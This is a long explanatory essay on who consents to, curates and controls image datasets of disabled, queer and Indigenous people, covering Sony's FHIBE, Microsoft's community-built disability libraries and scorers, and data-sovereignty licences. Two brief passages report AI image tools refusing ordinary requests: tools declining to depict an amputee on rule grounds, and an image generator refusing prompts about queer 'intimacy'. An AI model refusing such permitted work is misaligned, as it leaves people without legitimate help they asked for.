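Consent under the GDPR must be freely given. Sony's vendors paid participants at least their local minimum wage, and in many cases much more, according to Sony AI. This is clearly better than scraping, which pays nothing, but payment can also make it harder to refuse. Andrews and colleagues warn that payment can become an inducement when people take part out of economic need and against their own interests.

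Raising the fee doesn't guarantee real consent. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) advises researchers to pay a living wage, which may be higher than the legal minimum, but warns that excessive pay can unduly influence people. A low fee exploits participants, while a high one may persuade them to accept a risk they would otherwise avoid. It is hard to set a fair fee when that risk is arrest or being thrown out by one's family.

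FHIBE's fees also depend on how long people spent and which country they live in, which have little to do with the risk. Someone in a country with a low minimum wage and harsh laws against queer people may be paid less than a participant in Denmark for the same few hours, and be in more danger afterwards. Participants finish the work within a day, but Sony may keep their photographs for up to 20 years.

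Consent is also harder to ensure when vendors do the recruiting. In Atlanta, according to former workers, Google's contractor pressed people to sign without reading. Sony took more precautions. It approved vendors' advertisements in advance, required them to report how they set pay, and put its own email address on the consent form, but it still relied mostly on the vendors' accounts of what they told people. Tiffany Georgievski, a lawyer on the project, sees people's decision to join after reading about the risks as evidence that openness builds trust. That may be true, but some of them may have joined because they needed the work, and a signature doesn't show why someone signed.

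*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) cites a stricter test from the Consentful Tech Project, under which consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. FHIBE does well on informed and specific consent. Participants can withdraw their consent, though this may not reach copies already made. It is harder to judge whether participants were enthusiastic, and the people who declined might be the best ones to ask.

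Participants can leave FHIBE, but the datasheet describes no way for them to vote on what happens to it. Andrews and colleagues had suggested two ways to give participants more say. With dynamic consent, people use an online platform to approve or refuse each new use. Alternatively, a steering board or charitable trust of participants decides on everyone's behalf. Sony owns FHIBE outright, and it alone decided to move the photographs to another platform in 2026.

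## How does community-led curation work, and does it improve AI systems?

In community-led curation, members of the pictured group choose the images, describe them and govern their use, which gives them more say than Sony's benchmark does. Several disability organisations are working in this way with Microsoft researchers to build libraries of photographs that show how their members want image generators to depict them.

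*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three libraries, from Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa, which supports more than 3,000 blind and low-vision learners in Kenya; the Short Stature Society of Kenya, which has over 600 members; and Little People of America, which has over 7,500. Microsoft chose dwarfism, blindness and low vision after an image generator produced particularly poor results for them in an internal test. Two disability experts reviewed the pictures it had made for 662 prompts covering ten kinds of disability.

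### From ten photographs to 400

Each organisation signed a contract to take part in the research, put together 400 annotated photographs and release them openly, and was paid for its time. One person from each organisation led the work, three days a week for about three months. That is roughly 39 working days, or about ten photographs a day, and those days also covered learning about AI and consulting members.

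The researchers first asked colleagues how their communities should be represented, and got vague answers about independence and diversity. So they asked each project lead to pick about ten photographs and explain what made them good. The Blind Trust's lead chose two girls in school uniform using digital Braille devices, with shelves of bulky Braille books behind them, because the picture showed blind girls getting an education. He had struggled to find a single picture online that avoided the stereotype of a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog. The Short Stature Society's lead chose three footballers in the middle of a game.

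The leads then arranged their pictures as a magazine, with a cover and five feature pages, which made them decide which themes mattered most. All three included work but chose different kinds. The American organisation wanted ordinary jobs, including working from home. The Short Stature Society wanted politicians as well as bartenders and tea pickers, and the Blind Trust included a blind DJ and a blind photographer.

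Next, the leads took their themes to other members. At the Blind Trust's workshop in Nairobi, some participants objected to pictures of blind people in the countryside because they might reinforce stereotypes, while others feared that leaving out such pictures would marginalise rural members. The lead, who had assumed that blind people didn't farm, consulted people in rural areas and met many blind farmers. He then added farming to the library.

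Finally, the leads collected the photographs from members, existing archives and new photo sessions. The suggested plan was five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 pictures, for a total of about 400. The researchers wanted this balance so that no theme would dominate a model trained on the library, but it was hard to achieve. The Blind Trust found only seven pictures for the digital economy and 13 for farming, while the American organisation used three themes and had between 23 and 46 pictures in each sub-theme.

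Consent was harder to get when a picture showed several people. The Blind Trust's members agreed to exclude pictures with strangers and to ask relatives for permission. The trust's lead worked through schools and obtained guardians' approval to include children. The American lead asked adults with dwarfism for photographs from their childhoods, so the people pictured could consent themselves.

### What the leads wrote about each picture

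Each photograph comes with three kinds of annotation. The lead explains why the picture represents the community well. GPT-4o, a language model, then uses this explanation and the photograph to write a prompt for an image generator. The lead also draws up to five labelled boxes around important people, animals or objects.

One photograph shows a blind shop owner arranging her shelves with a sighted assistant. The lead explained that the orderly layout lets her remember her stock and run the business with little help. An ordinary caption might mention only two women in a shop, or only a blind woman, and a generator trained on that caption would not learn what the owner was doing.

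The boxes caused more trouble than the explanations. Leads weren't sure what an AI system needed to know, and at first they marked things like a wall clock. The researchers then asked them to mark only people, animals and objects that mattered to their community. The labels improved but were still inconsistent, with a footstool marked in some pictures but not others.

The leads also judged AI-generated pictures and noticed details that a general-purpose program would probably miss. The Short Stature Society's lead gave a low rating to a picture of a person of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard, because the person looked more like a child in uniform and the stool would be easy to fall off. People of short stature use folding stools with an extra step.

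### A prosthetics company builds its own library

Ottobock, a German company that makes artificial limbs, has used the same software to build two datasets, one for arms and one for legs, which it released on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly* (Zerfass, 2026) reports that each dataset had about 400 images and up to 100 videos, and that more than 60 people had sent in material.

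Andreas Onea, an Austrian swimmer and television presenter who lost his left arm at the age of six, leads the arm group. When he asked AI tools to draw him as an action figure, he got pictures with two arms, half an arm or a shapeless stump. Some tools refused, on the grounds that showing an amputation would break their rules.

Ottobock prosthesis users defined good representation for these datasets, and some of the pictures came from the company's own image collections. Ottobock's *We're showing AI what it's been missing* explains that the users chose themes such as work, family and daily independence, annotated the pictures and decided what to leave out. These users are a narrower group than everyone with a missing limb, because some people use another company's products and some wear no prosthesis. Onea himself used to take off his prosthesis to present television programmes. A generator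 trained mainly on such pictures might learn to add an artificial limb to every amputee, much as many generators now add a wheelchair to every disabled person.

### Teaching a program to judge pictures

The project's strongest test is of programs that judge pictures rather than generate them. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes three such programs, one for each of the first three organisations, trained to predict how the community's project lead would rate a generated picture.

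The researchers gave 100 prompts from each library to three image generators, GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which produced 300 pictures per community. The project lead rated each picture from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers had considered asking which of two pictures was better, but leads found this difficult when the pictures were bad in different ways, for example when one made an adult look like a child and the other left out the disability.

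Each scorer is a fine-tuned version of Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that reads images and text. The researchers used 210 of the 300 ratings for training and the rest to pick the best version. Training took two to three and a half hours on a single graphics processor. An organisation could therefore train a scorer without much computing power, though collecting the ratings takes far more human effort.

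For the final test, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and generated 90 to 120 pictures per community. The same leads rated these too. The researchers then compared the leads' ratings with those of the scorers and of six other programs, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

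A τ of 1 means the program and the lead put the pictures in the same order, and 0 means the program does no better than chance. If no pictures are tied, a τ of 0.5 means the two put 75 of every 100 pairs in the same order.

| Program | Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | People with dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between picture and text) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
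| HPSv2 (general human taste) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore (match between picture and text) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| VQ² (questions about the picture) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The community scorer came first in every column. It clearly beat the same model without fine-tuning, so it learned something from the ratings. It also scored higher than LLaVAScore, the strongest general-purpose program overall, in all three communities, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, and the threshold was about 0.017 because the researchers tested three communities. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it claims a significant improvement over widely used measures. A test with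 more pictures might show whether the scorer's lead over LLaVAScore is real.

The scorer for blind and low-vision people was weak. With a τ of 0.22, it would agree with the lead on about 61 of every 100 pairs, where guessing would give 50. But part of the disagreement may come from the lead. He rated some pictures again six months later, and the researchers compared the two rounds using a weighted kappa:

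κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Squaring makes a disagreement of two points count four times as much as a disagreement of one. Agreement between the lead's two rounds of ratings was κ = 0.54, and agreement between the scorer and the lead was κ = 0.24. The scorers for the two dwarfism communities reached 0.44 and 0.46. When the lead changed a rating, it was often because he noticed a mistake he had missed before, such as a badly drawn assistive device or a blindfold. A scorer trained on the first round would have learned to overlook the same mistakes.

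The researchers also used the scorers as a filter, showing users only the pictures that scored 4 or 5. The version without fine-tuning let through 95 to 100 percent of the pictures, good or bad. The community scorers let through 20 to 50 percent of the bad pictures and 69 to 90 percent of the good ones. If a generator makes 50 good and 50 bad pictures, and the filter keeps 80 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones, users see 40 good and 20 bad pictures. The share of bad pictures falls from half to a third.

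This helps users, but they would still see many bad pictures. To protect the leads, the researchers had already removed the worst pictures by hand, including sexual or violent images, people with dwarfism drawn as elves, and pictures that left out the disability. They warn that nobody has tested whether the scorers can detect such extreme cases. A public product that used a scorer would need another filter for them.

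The test also provides little evidence about newer generators, which may make different mistakes. All the pictures came from three models available when the researchers collected the ratings. The new prompts deliberately covered subjects similar to those in the libraries, so the test didn't show how a scorer handles an unfamiliar scene.

### Has a library improved an image generator?

No published study shows that any of these libraries has made an image generator draw better pictures. Thieme and colleagues write that future work needs to show how best to use the libraries to improve AI models. If a generator can't draw a Braille display, a scorer can only reject its attempts.

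Microsoft has said that its own products have improved. According to Disability Scoop's *Microsoft Tweaking AI Depictions Of People With Autism, Other Conditions* (2025), the company was changing how Bing Image Creator and M365 Copilot drew dwarfism, blindness, low vision and limb difference. Earlier versions had drawn people with dwarfism as fantasy characters and blind people in blindfolds, and could not draw limb differences at all. Microsoft had worked with disabled people and other experts to train its models. But the article gives no measurements and does not mention the libraries. Ottobock released its datasets eight months after the announcement, so they probably don't explain the change in how the products draw limb differences.

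There are good reasons to think a library could help. Thieme told Zerfass that her team had found that models can learn from considerably less data if the data are good. Similarly, in the earlier skin disease study, a few hundred well-labelled photographs closed a gap in diagnosis, but they helped because the developers fine-tuned their models on them. Adding 400 pictures to a collection the size of MONET, which has 103.8 million images, would change about 0.0004 percent of the data and have little effect on the generator. A developer would have to fine-tune on the library, give its pictures to the generator as examples, or use a scorer to reward good pictures during training.

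Fine-tuning could also replace one stereotype with another. Almost all the education pictures that the Blind Trust's lead chose show someone using an assistive device, because he wanted to convey that technology makes schooling possible. His reason was sound, but image generators tend to exaggerate patterns in their data, so one fine-tuned on the library could start to show every blind student using a Braille device.

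A convincing test would compare the same generator before and after fine-tuning, using prompts that the library doesn't cover. Community members who did not help build the library would rate the pictures without knowing which version made them. The developer would also need to check that pictures of other people did not get worse.

### Who decides the labels?

Communities can also help decide how a dataset describes people, even if someone else collects the pictures. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, has published *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* for organisations that collect information such as race, gender or disability. Under the guidelines, organisations should prioritise people's right to identify themselves, define fairness together with the people affected, and treat consent as ongoing.

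The choice of categories can matter as much as who applies them. The company in the earlier example wanted to test its nudity filter on photographs labelled "trans". Trans advisers might point out that the filter can't detect gender identity and probably reacts to chests, scars or swimwear. Sorting the photographs by these visible features might locate the fault more precisely, without creating a list of trans people.

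Queer in AI, a volunteer-run network of queer researchers, surveys its own community, and its members, rather than an outside company, decide what to ask. This makes the categories more likely to fit the people answering. But members of an AI research network probably don't represent queer people in general, and people who would be in danger if their answers were discovered may not respond. A survey can help a group plan its activities and learn which words its members prefer, but it can't show how well an image generator depicts people.

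The disability libraries also let organisations choose the wording. The Short Stature Society's lead used "people of short stature", while the American lead preferred "people with dwarfism". Members who donated photographs asked the American lead what language would describe them, and she could tell them that she, not Microsoft, would decide.

This still isn't the same as letting each person describe themselves. The American lead followed a template that recorded each person's age, gender, culture or race, type of dwarfism and activity. One published prompt describes a person with dwarfism due to osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones fragile. Most strangers could see from the photograph that the person is short but couldn't name the diagnosis.

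| Dataset | Who chose the categories | Who assigned them | Who can see them for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Diversity in Faces | IBM | Computer programs | Researchers who received the dataset |
| Sony's FHIBE | Sony | Mostly the person pictured | Registered users, though Sony withholds some traits, including disability |
| The three disability libraries | Each organisation, within a structure that Microsoft designed | Each organisation's project lead | People who meet the organisation's conditions for access |

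The libraries are meant to show that the people in them are disabled, whereas FHIBE hides which of its participants are. Showing this is reasonable when people's disabilities are visible and they want the public to see them. It would be much more dangerous to identify people in a library of trans people or gay couples in a country where the police might look at the pictures. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three organisations wrote their own licences to limit misuse, and the remaining concerns about enforcing them.

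People can also take part by deciding what to test. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) asked 21 people with various disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs to write and edit their own prompts for image generators. They argue that researchers usually lead such evaluations and treat raters as consumers. In the community scorer study, the leads' explanations shaped the training prompts, but the researchers wrote the 40 prompts for the final test.

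### Can a few people speak for thousands?

The three organisations consulted their members to very different degrees.

| Organisation | Members or learners | People consulted on the themes | Groups that were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa | Over 3,000 | 16 at a full-day workshop | Rural members, younger children and students |
| Short Stature Society of Kenya | Over 600 | 57, in interviews and group sessions | Elderly members |
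| Little People of America | Over 7,500 | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | The LGBTQ group, the inclusion director and the young adults' coordinator |

The Short Stature Society reached nearly one in ten of its members. The Blind Trust's workshop included about one in 200 of its learners, though its lead later consulted more than 50 people on trips to towns and villages. Little People of America consulted only people who already held positions in the organisation, and its themes changed the least afterwards. This may be because its leaders agreed with the project lead, but members with less influence had less opportunity to disagree.

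The scorers reflect an even narrower range of views, because only one lead from each organisation rated the pictures. According to Choksi and colleagues, two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. A scorer could closely match one lead's ratings and still not reflect what many other members want.

Microsoft's researchers give good reasons for choosing organisations with a defined membership. They didn't want to assume that all disabled people, or all blind people, share one identity. A blind person in Kenya may use different devices from one in the United States and want to show the world something different. The organisations also had ways of settling disagreements and could reach people a technology company would have missed, such as the blind farmers. Thieme and colleagues accept that no process includes everyone, but argue that a community should decide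 who speaks for it. The researchers who built the scorers add that the leads earned the authority to rate pictures for others by spending months agreeing on themes with them.

This is a better reason to choose an organisation over an anonymous crowd of paid annotators than to rely on one rater. The lead's ratings alone can't show how much members disagree. If ten other members rated the same 100 pictures, the researchers could see whether the community mostly agreed or whether the average hid a dispute, such as the one between urban and rural members. Those ratings would also show whether the scorer agreed with the community or only with the lead.

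### Who benefits, and who does the work?

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look fair without giving them real influence. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue that participation can empower people but that companies can also co-opt it. They ask who should benefit most.

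Microsoft has an interest in these libraries because it sells image generators that draw disabled people badly. It chose the disabilities for the first three libraries, designed the steps and wrote the software. Its researchers were all company employees based in Western countries, though three had personal experience of disability. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that their structure influenced how the organisations defined themselves.

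Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* says each library belongs to the organisation that built it, which decides whether and how to share it. In Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses*, project co-lead Cecily Morrison says that what is right "is not something that Microsoft should decide". Martin Böhm of Ottobock says the community, not researchers or brand teams, decides what counts as good representation.

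The organisations controlled which pictures to include and which words to use. They had less freedom over whether to publish, because the contracts for the first three libraries already called for open release of the finished datasets. An organisation that decided halfway through that publication was too dangerous would have had to renegotiate its agreement with Microsoft, its sponsor. Open release has an advantage over a private arrangement, because Microsoft's competitors can use the libraries too.

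Ottobock has a more direct interest, because pictures of people living well with artificial limbs are good publicity for a company that sells them. It is promoting its datasets through an advertising campaign called "Dear AI". The pictures can still be accurate, and people with missing limbs may benefit from them. But a charity or a members' association with nothing to sell might have included more people who have tried a prosthesis and prefer to live without one.

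The work also falls on people whom the technology has already treated badly. Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise participation as work and to watch for projects that extract it from communities. Microsoft paid the organisations, but the leads still found that repeatedly adjusting their collections to suit an AI model was tiring and time-consuming. Representing white, non-disabled people took no comparable effort, because web scraping had already supplied millions of pictures of them.

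The researchers tried to make the work less unpleasant by asking people for good pictures instead of having them study insulting ones. They argue that having marginalised people search for a model's worst failures can exploit them and harm their mental health. The leads said they had enjoyed working with other members and were proud of the results, and one called it a "life changing opportunity". But they were paid partners talking to the company that had funded them, and people from all three organisations co-wrote the paper that reports their views. Independent interviews would be stronger evidence, particularly interviews with members who refused to donate a photograph.

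## Who should control the data, and when is it better to stay out?

The three disability organisations chose the photographs for their libraries, but their contracts already called for open release. Indigenous peoples have done much of the work on who should control data after collection. Under their principle of data sovereignty, a people or community governs the data about itself, whoever stores them.

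Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, explains why individual rights are not enough. Technology companies can link records and draw conclusions about a whole group, regardless of what individual members agreed to. A program trained on a few hundred volunteers' photographs can pick out strangers who look like them, so the only sure protection is for the whole group to refuse.

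### Four principles and a licence

The best-known statement of data sovereignty is the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) describes how participants at a workshop in Botswana drafted them in 2018. Scientists already had the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The drafters thought these covered the technical side well enough, and added principles about people and purposes.

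If a university holds photographs of a tribe's members, collective benefit means that the tribe can use the pictures for its own ends and gains from what others build with them. Authority to control means that the tribe sets the rules, even though the pictures are on the university's server. Responsibility means that the university must help the tribe develop its own data skills. Ethics means that the tribe judges the harms, the benefits and any future use.

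The principles have no legal force of their own. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy, according to Kukutai. But a group that holds its own data can write these principles into an ordinary contract, as Te Hiku Media has done.

The tribes of New Zealand's far north set up Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster, more than 30 years ago to revive the Māori language. The broadcaster has about 1,000 hours of recorded speech and trains its language tools only on material that people contributed with full consent and still own, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. It has turned down corporate offers to buy the recordings (*IKTRACE*, 2026).

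Outsiders can use some of the tools online under a Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after a Māori word that means something close to guardianship. They must first sign a binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building their own collections of Māori language data. People who send recordings through the tools keep guardianship of them. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) also lists discrimination and persecution as forbidden uses.

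In its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media explains that it doesn't simply publish everything because most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public data and tools. Open access would therefore mainly help outsiders and amount to a digital form of colonisation. The same is true of photographs, since a company with its own data centres can do far more with 400 free pictures than a members' association can.

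### Who decides for people without a government?

*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) recommends CARE, and an older Canadian set of First Nations principles called OCAP, as models for technology for disabled people. The main difficulty in borrowing them is that many tribes have recognised leaders and a membership, while disabled people have associations but no government. Carroll and colleagues themselves distinguish sovereign Indigenous nations from Indigenous groups without sovereignty. For queer people, a membership roll would itself be dangerous.

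Queer in AI, the network of queer researchers, had a president and officers for its first two years. It then dropped them, partly because it concluded that no small group could represent all queer people (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023, *Queer In AI*). A loose network can run a survey, but it would struggle to agree on a licence or sue someone for breaking it. In a community with strong leaders, those leaders could use their control to keep unpopular members, such as queer people, out of the images.

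Control also depends on knowing where the data are. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that New Zealand's universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold, so neither the universities nor Māori can govern those data. Brown and colleagues want catalogue entries that record Māori interests in each dataset. But in a country that imprisons gay people, a catalogue of every file about them would help the police.

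### What can each access rule enforce?

The weakest rule is a request, such as the digital labels that communities can attach to material in public collections to state how they want others to treat it. The labels come from an organisation called Local Contexts, and the Passamaquoddy tribe of northeastern North America has used them for wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Kukutai says the labels aren't legally enforceable, though they help institutions that want to behave well. A New Zealand government lab uses Te Hiku's licence by default for cultural content and writes the terms into the image or video itself, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. This keeps people from losing the terms by accident, but a determined user can still crop them out.

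A licence on an open download lets the data holder sue anyone who breaches it, but the holder has to discover the breach, identify the culprit and pay for a lawsuit, possibly abroad. Approving each user in advance, as Sony does with FHIBE, makes this easier because the holder knows who has copies.

Data holders have much more power when they don't hand over the data. Te Hiku can stop serving anyone who breaks its agreement, leaving them with only the tool's past answers. Similarly, the US standards agency NIST tests face recognition by running companies' software on photographs that it doesn't share. A community could do the same by running a company's nudity filter on a test set of pictures of trans people and returning only the error rates.

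| Access rule | What an outsider receives | What the holder can do about misuse | What the holder can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download with a licence | The photographs and labels | Sue a user it can identify | Anonymous use and further copying |
| Download after approval | The photographs and labels | Refuse applicants, demand deletion, sue | Misuse that nobody reports |
| Use of an online tool | The tool's answers | Refuse applicants, log requests, cut off access | Training another model on saved answers |
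| Analysis without release | Totals or scores | Check each question before answering it | Theft or a court order, since it still has everything |

Families who record their histories with Āhau, a Māori technology company, encrypt the records on their own devices or on a computer that their kin group runs, so the company has no copy to lose or surrender. This suits records that relatives want to share with one another, but an auditor testing a face detector would have to collect the photographs from every device or run the test on each one.

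### The price of an open library

Anyone can use an open library, including people the community would refuse. A developer could fine-tune an image generator on the Short Stature Society's 400 photographs to get better pictures of footballers and politicians, but someone else could use the same photographs to make more convincing mocking images. The Society's licence may forbid this, but a person who posts insults anonymously is unlikely to ask permission or be caught. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a collection can be fully open and still violate a community's collective authority.

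Closing the library could also leave image generators unchanged. Large developers already have billions of scraped pictures, so one that had to apply separately to dozens of organisations might not bother, and its generator would go on drawing blind people in blindfolds. Te Hiku can benefit from its recordings without sharing them because it builds its own tools with them, but an association with 600 members can't build an image generator. The case for openness is therefore strongest when a group needs other people's models to change and being recognised puts its members in little danger.

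As a compromise, an organisation could publish its community scorer and keep its members' photographs private, since the scorers learned from generated pictures and a project lead's ratings. Someone could still misuse the scorer by searching for the pictures it rates worst, but it would not reveal members' faces.

### When better accuracy does more harm

All these rules apply once somebody has decided to collect data. Some people refuse collection altogether, for three reasons that are easy to confuse. They may think that greater accuracy makes a harmful system worse, that fixed labels misdescribe people whose identities change, or that nobody can protect certain groups once a list of their members exists.

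In August 2017, when researchers were pressing companies to make facial recognition work on Black faces, the programmer and organiser Nabil Hassein published *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. Hassein (2017) sympathises with the wish to remove bias from software but asks who would benefit from reliably identifying Black people. His main concern is the police. Baltimore's force had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein sees no reason to help the state recognise his community, and suggests demanding that police be forbidden to use such systems.

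Some invented numbers show when he is right. Suppose police search footage of a protest with 100 Black demonstrators in it. Their program correctly names 60 of them and wrongly names ten people who were elsewhere. A new version, trained on more Black faces, correctly names 90 and wrongly names two. It spares eight innocent people and exposes 30 more demonstrators. If being correctly named does a demonstrator harm c, and being wrongly named does someone harm w, the new version does more harm overall when

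30c > 8w

or when c is more than about a quarter of w. For a demonstrator who could lose a job or go to prison, it easily might be. If the footage shows a murder instead, correctly naming the killer is a benefit and the improvement is worth having. Hassein's argument therefore depends on who runs the system and what for. He expects that the people who control facial recognition on any large scale will mostly be oppressors for the foreseeable future, and readers who trust their police more will reach a different answer.

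After reports that Google's contractors had scanned homeless people, the activist Malkia Cyril made a similar argument. Cyril accepted that facial recognition systems misidentify Black and brown faces more often, but said the goal "should not be to improve the accuracy" of something so invasive. MediaJustice reproduced the comment in *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*.

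### Labels that stay the same while people change

Os Keyes, who later helped audit the HRT Transgender Dataset, argues that training on more trans people can't fix programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017. All but three treated gender as having exactly two categories, and 42 treated it as something that can't change. In one, the researchers suspected that a face tagged as female was a man in a wig, without considering that the person might be trans.

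Keyes concedes that researchers have built versions that include trans people. But these still sort everyone into fixed categories, and no list covers every non-binary gender. The deeper objection is that any such program assigns a gender from outside, whereas being trans means a person's own knowledge of their gender overrides what others assigned. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system for assigning gender without consent "a contradiction in terms".

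Most proposed uses of gender recognition don't let people correct the program's guess. If they did, a defender could argue that the program only guesses what people would say about themselves, as it might guess their age. Some papers suggested cameras that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet. According to Keyes (2019), in *The Body Instrumental*, Berlin's ticket machines scanned faces in 2019 to give women a discount for Equal Pay Day. If a machine took a trans woman for a man, she would have had to persuade someone to overrule it to get the discount.

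In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology, about gender recognition and its possible uses in marketing, security and robots. None of the 13 could think of a benefit to the people being scanned. Seven said that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than by a person. Some of them pointed out that you can correct a person but not a machine, and others thought a computer's verdict would seem more objective and therefore hurt more. Three said it would be better, including one who said she would conclude that the machine was stupid, and three said it would be the same.

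The objection is weaker for labels that people choose for themselves, which Keyes recommends. Queer in AI objects to methods that treat queer identity as known and unchanging, yet it collects demographic data because nobody can show how queer scientists fare without it. Its 2021–22 survey let people choose several categories, and the 252 respondents account for 383 entries under gender. A dataset with one gender field per person would have discarded much of this information. The published results omit exact figures for options with fewer than four responses.

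A label that was right when someone gave it can become wrong. Hamidi and colleagues recommend letting people change or withdraw their gender information over time. A company can do this in its own database, but copies already downloaded from a public dataset will keep the old answer. For someone who has since transitioned, that answer may record a former identity they wanted to leave behind.

### Lists that nobody can take back

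The 13 people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed also feared how others would use automatic gender recognition when its answers were correct. All of them thought someone could use it to discriminate. One imagined detectors outside public toilets, and another imagined a registry that would shut trans people out of government jobs. *Hyper-visible*, an essay published by the Schirn, a German art museum, describes being hard for machines to classify as a kind of protection for queer people.

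A careful custodian can lower the danger but has to succeed every year. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a list of trans people reaches someone who would use it against them, through a theft, a subpoena or a change of government. Over 20 years, the period for which Sony may keep FHIBE's photographs, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or one in three. The 2 percent is invented, and the risk in some countries may be far lower or higher. But the people on the list can't change their faces afterwards as they would change a stolen password, and a custodian's good record so far says little about the next government.

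This argument doesn't depend on how accurate any system is or how well the labels fit. It applies most strongly to traits that a photograph doesn't reveal and that a state punishes. It hardly applies to a workplace photo of someone publicly known to use a wheelchair.

### Staying out doesn't stop the system

One of the technologists Hamidi and colleagues interviewed thought automatic gender recognition was harmful and didn't work, but expected that there would "always be someone willing to deploy it". Police in the United States have used facial recognition without waiting for people's consent. An article on Harvard University's science policy site reports that by 2016 about 117 million American adults had photographs in facial recognition networks that police used, many of them from driving licences. Refusing to join a research dataset doesn't remove anyone from those networks.

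A face recognition program makes more errors on groups that are rare in its training data. Suppose police compare a photograph with 100,000 pictures of Black women. If the program confuses one pair of strangers in a million, about one search in ten will produce a false match. If it confuses one pair in 10,000 because it was trained on few such faces, each search will produce about ten. Any of those women could be wrongly arrested, as Nijeer Parks was, whether or not she agreed with the boycott.

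A boycott also needs almost everyone to join. A few hundred photographs were enough to close the gap in the skin disease study, so a developer may need only a few hundred volunteers, or may scrape the images without asking anyone. People who withhold their pictures mostly protect themselves from exposure, which may be reason enough, but they are unlikely to stop a system from working.

A legal ban would avoid both problems, and Hassein asked for one. However, he called for a ban on "such unreliable surveillance technologies", and these technologies can become reliable. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru audited released improved versions within seven months. If the errors disappeared, campaigners who object only to errors would no longer have an argument, but others could still object to what police do with correct matches.

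Keyes tells designers to avoid automatic gender recognition. Hamidi and colleagues don't go that far, but they ask developers who do build it to use databases that represent their users, though not at the expense of marginalised people's privacy. They give the scraping of trans people's images as an example of how that privacy is violated.

### Yes to one system, no to another

Hassein's argument about police cameras gives a Black patient no reason to refuse a program that diagnoses skin cancer, because greater accuracy only helps the patient. Ovalle and colleagues argue that the medical profession was fatally slow to respond to HIV and AIDS until activists forced it to act, and that a field that had included queer people might have saved many lives. They mean inclusion in the profession as well as in research, but doctors can't learn how treatments affect trans patients without some record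 of which patients are trans.

A group can accept one system and refuse another only if data collected for the first can't be used for the second. Sometimes the type of image prevents that reuse. A close-up of a mole can train a diagnostic program but is useless for recognising a face. A full face scan, like those Google's contractors collected for phone unlocking, could be just as useful to the police, so only access rules separate the two uses.

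Indigenous communities in the United States need police to find missing and murdered relatives, but have reason to want control over the records. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) quotes a call for "Indigenous data keepers" and proposes software that would let Tribal governments share data with state and federal criminal databases while approving, denying and auditing each request. This would let a Tribal government help with a search without opening all its records to every officer, though it would still have to rely on the police not to keep the data they receive.

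Recent statements from affected people are just as mixed. In November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig led a workshop on the "colonial grab on our data" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Craig sees information as a living treasure that people look after but don't own, and she wants it to stay in Māori hands, which is a demand for control rather than a refusal to take part. Taylor and colleagues gave 13 queer artists free use of GPT-4 and the image generator DALL·E 3 for five weeks. The systems avoided sexual content and were relentlessly cheerful, but some of the artists still found them worth using. One asked for pictures of "intimacy" 24 times, was refused five times, and left gaps for the refusals in a collage of the results, suggesting that queer intimacy might lie in what the program can't draw.

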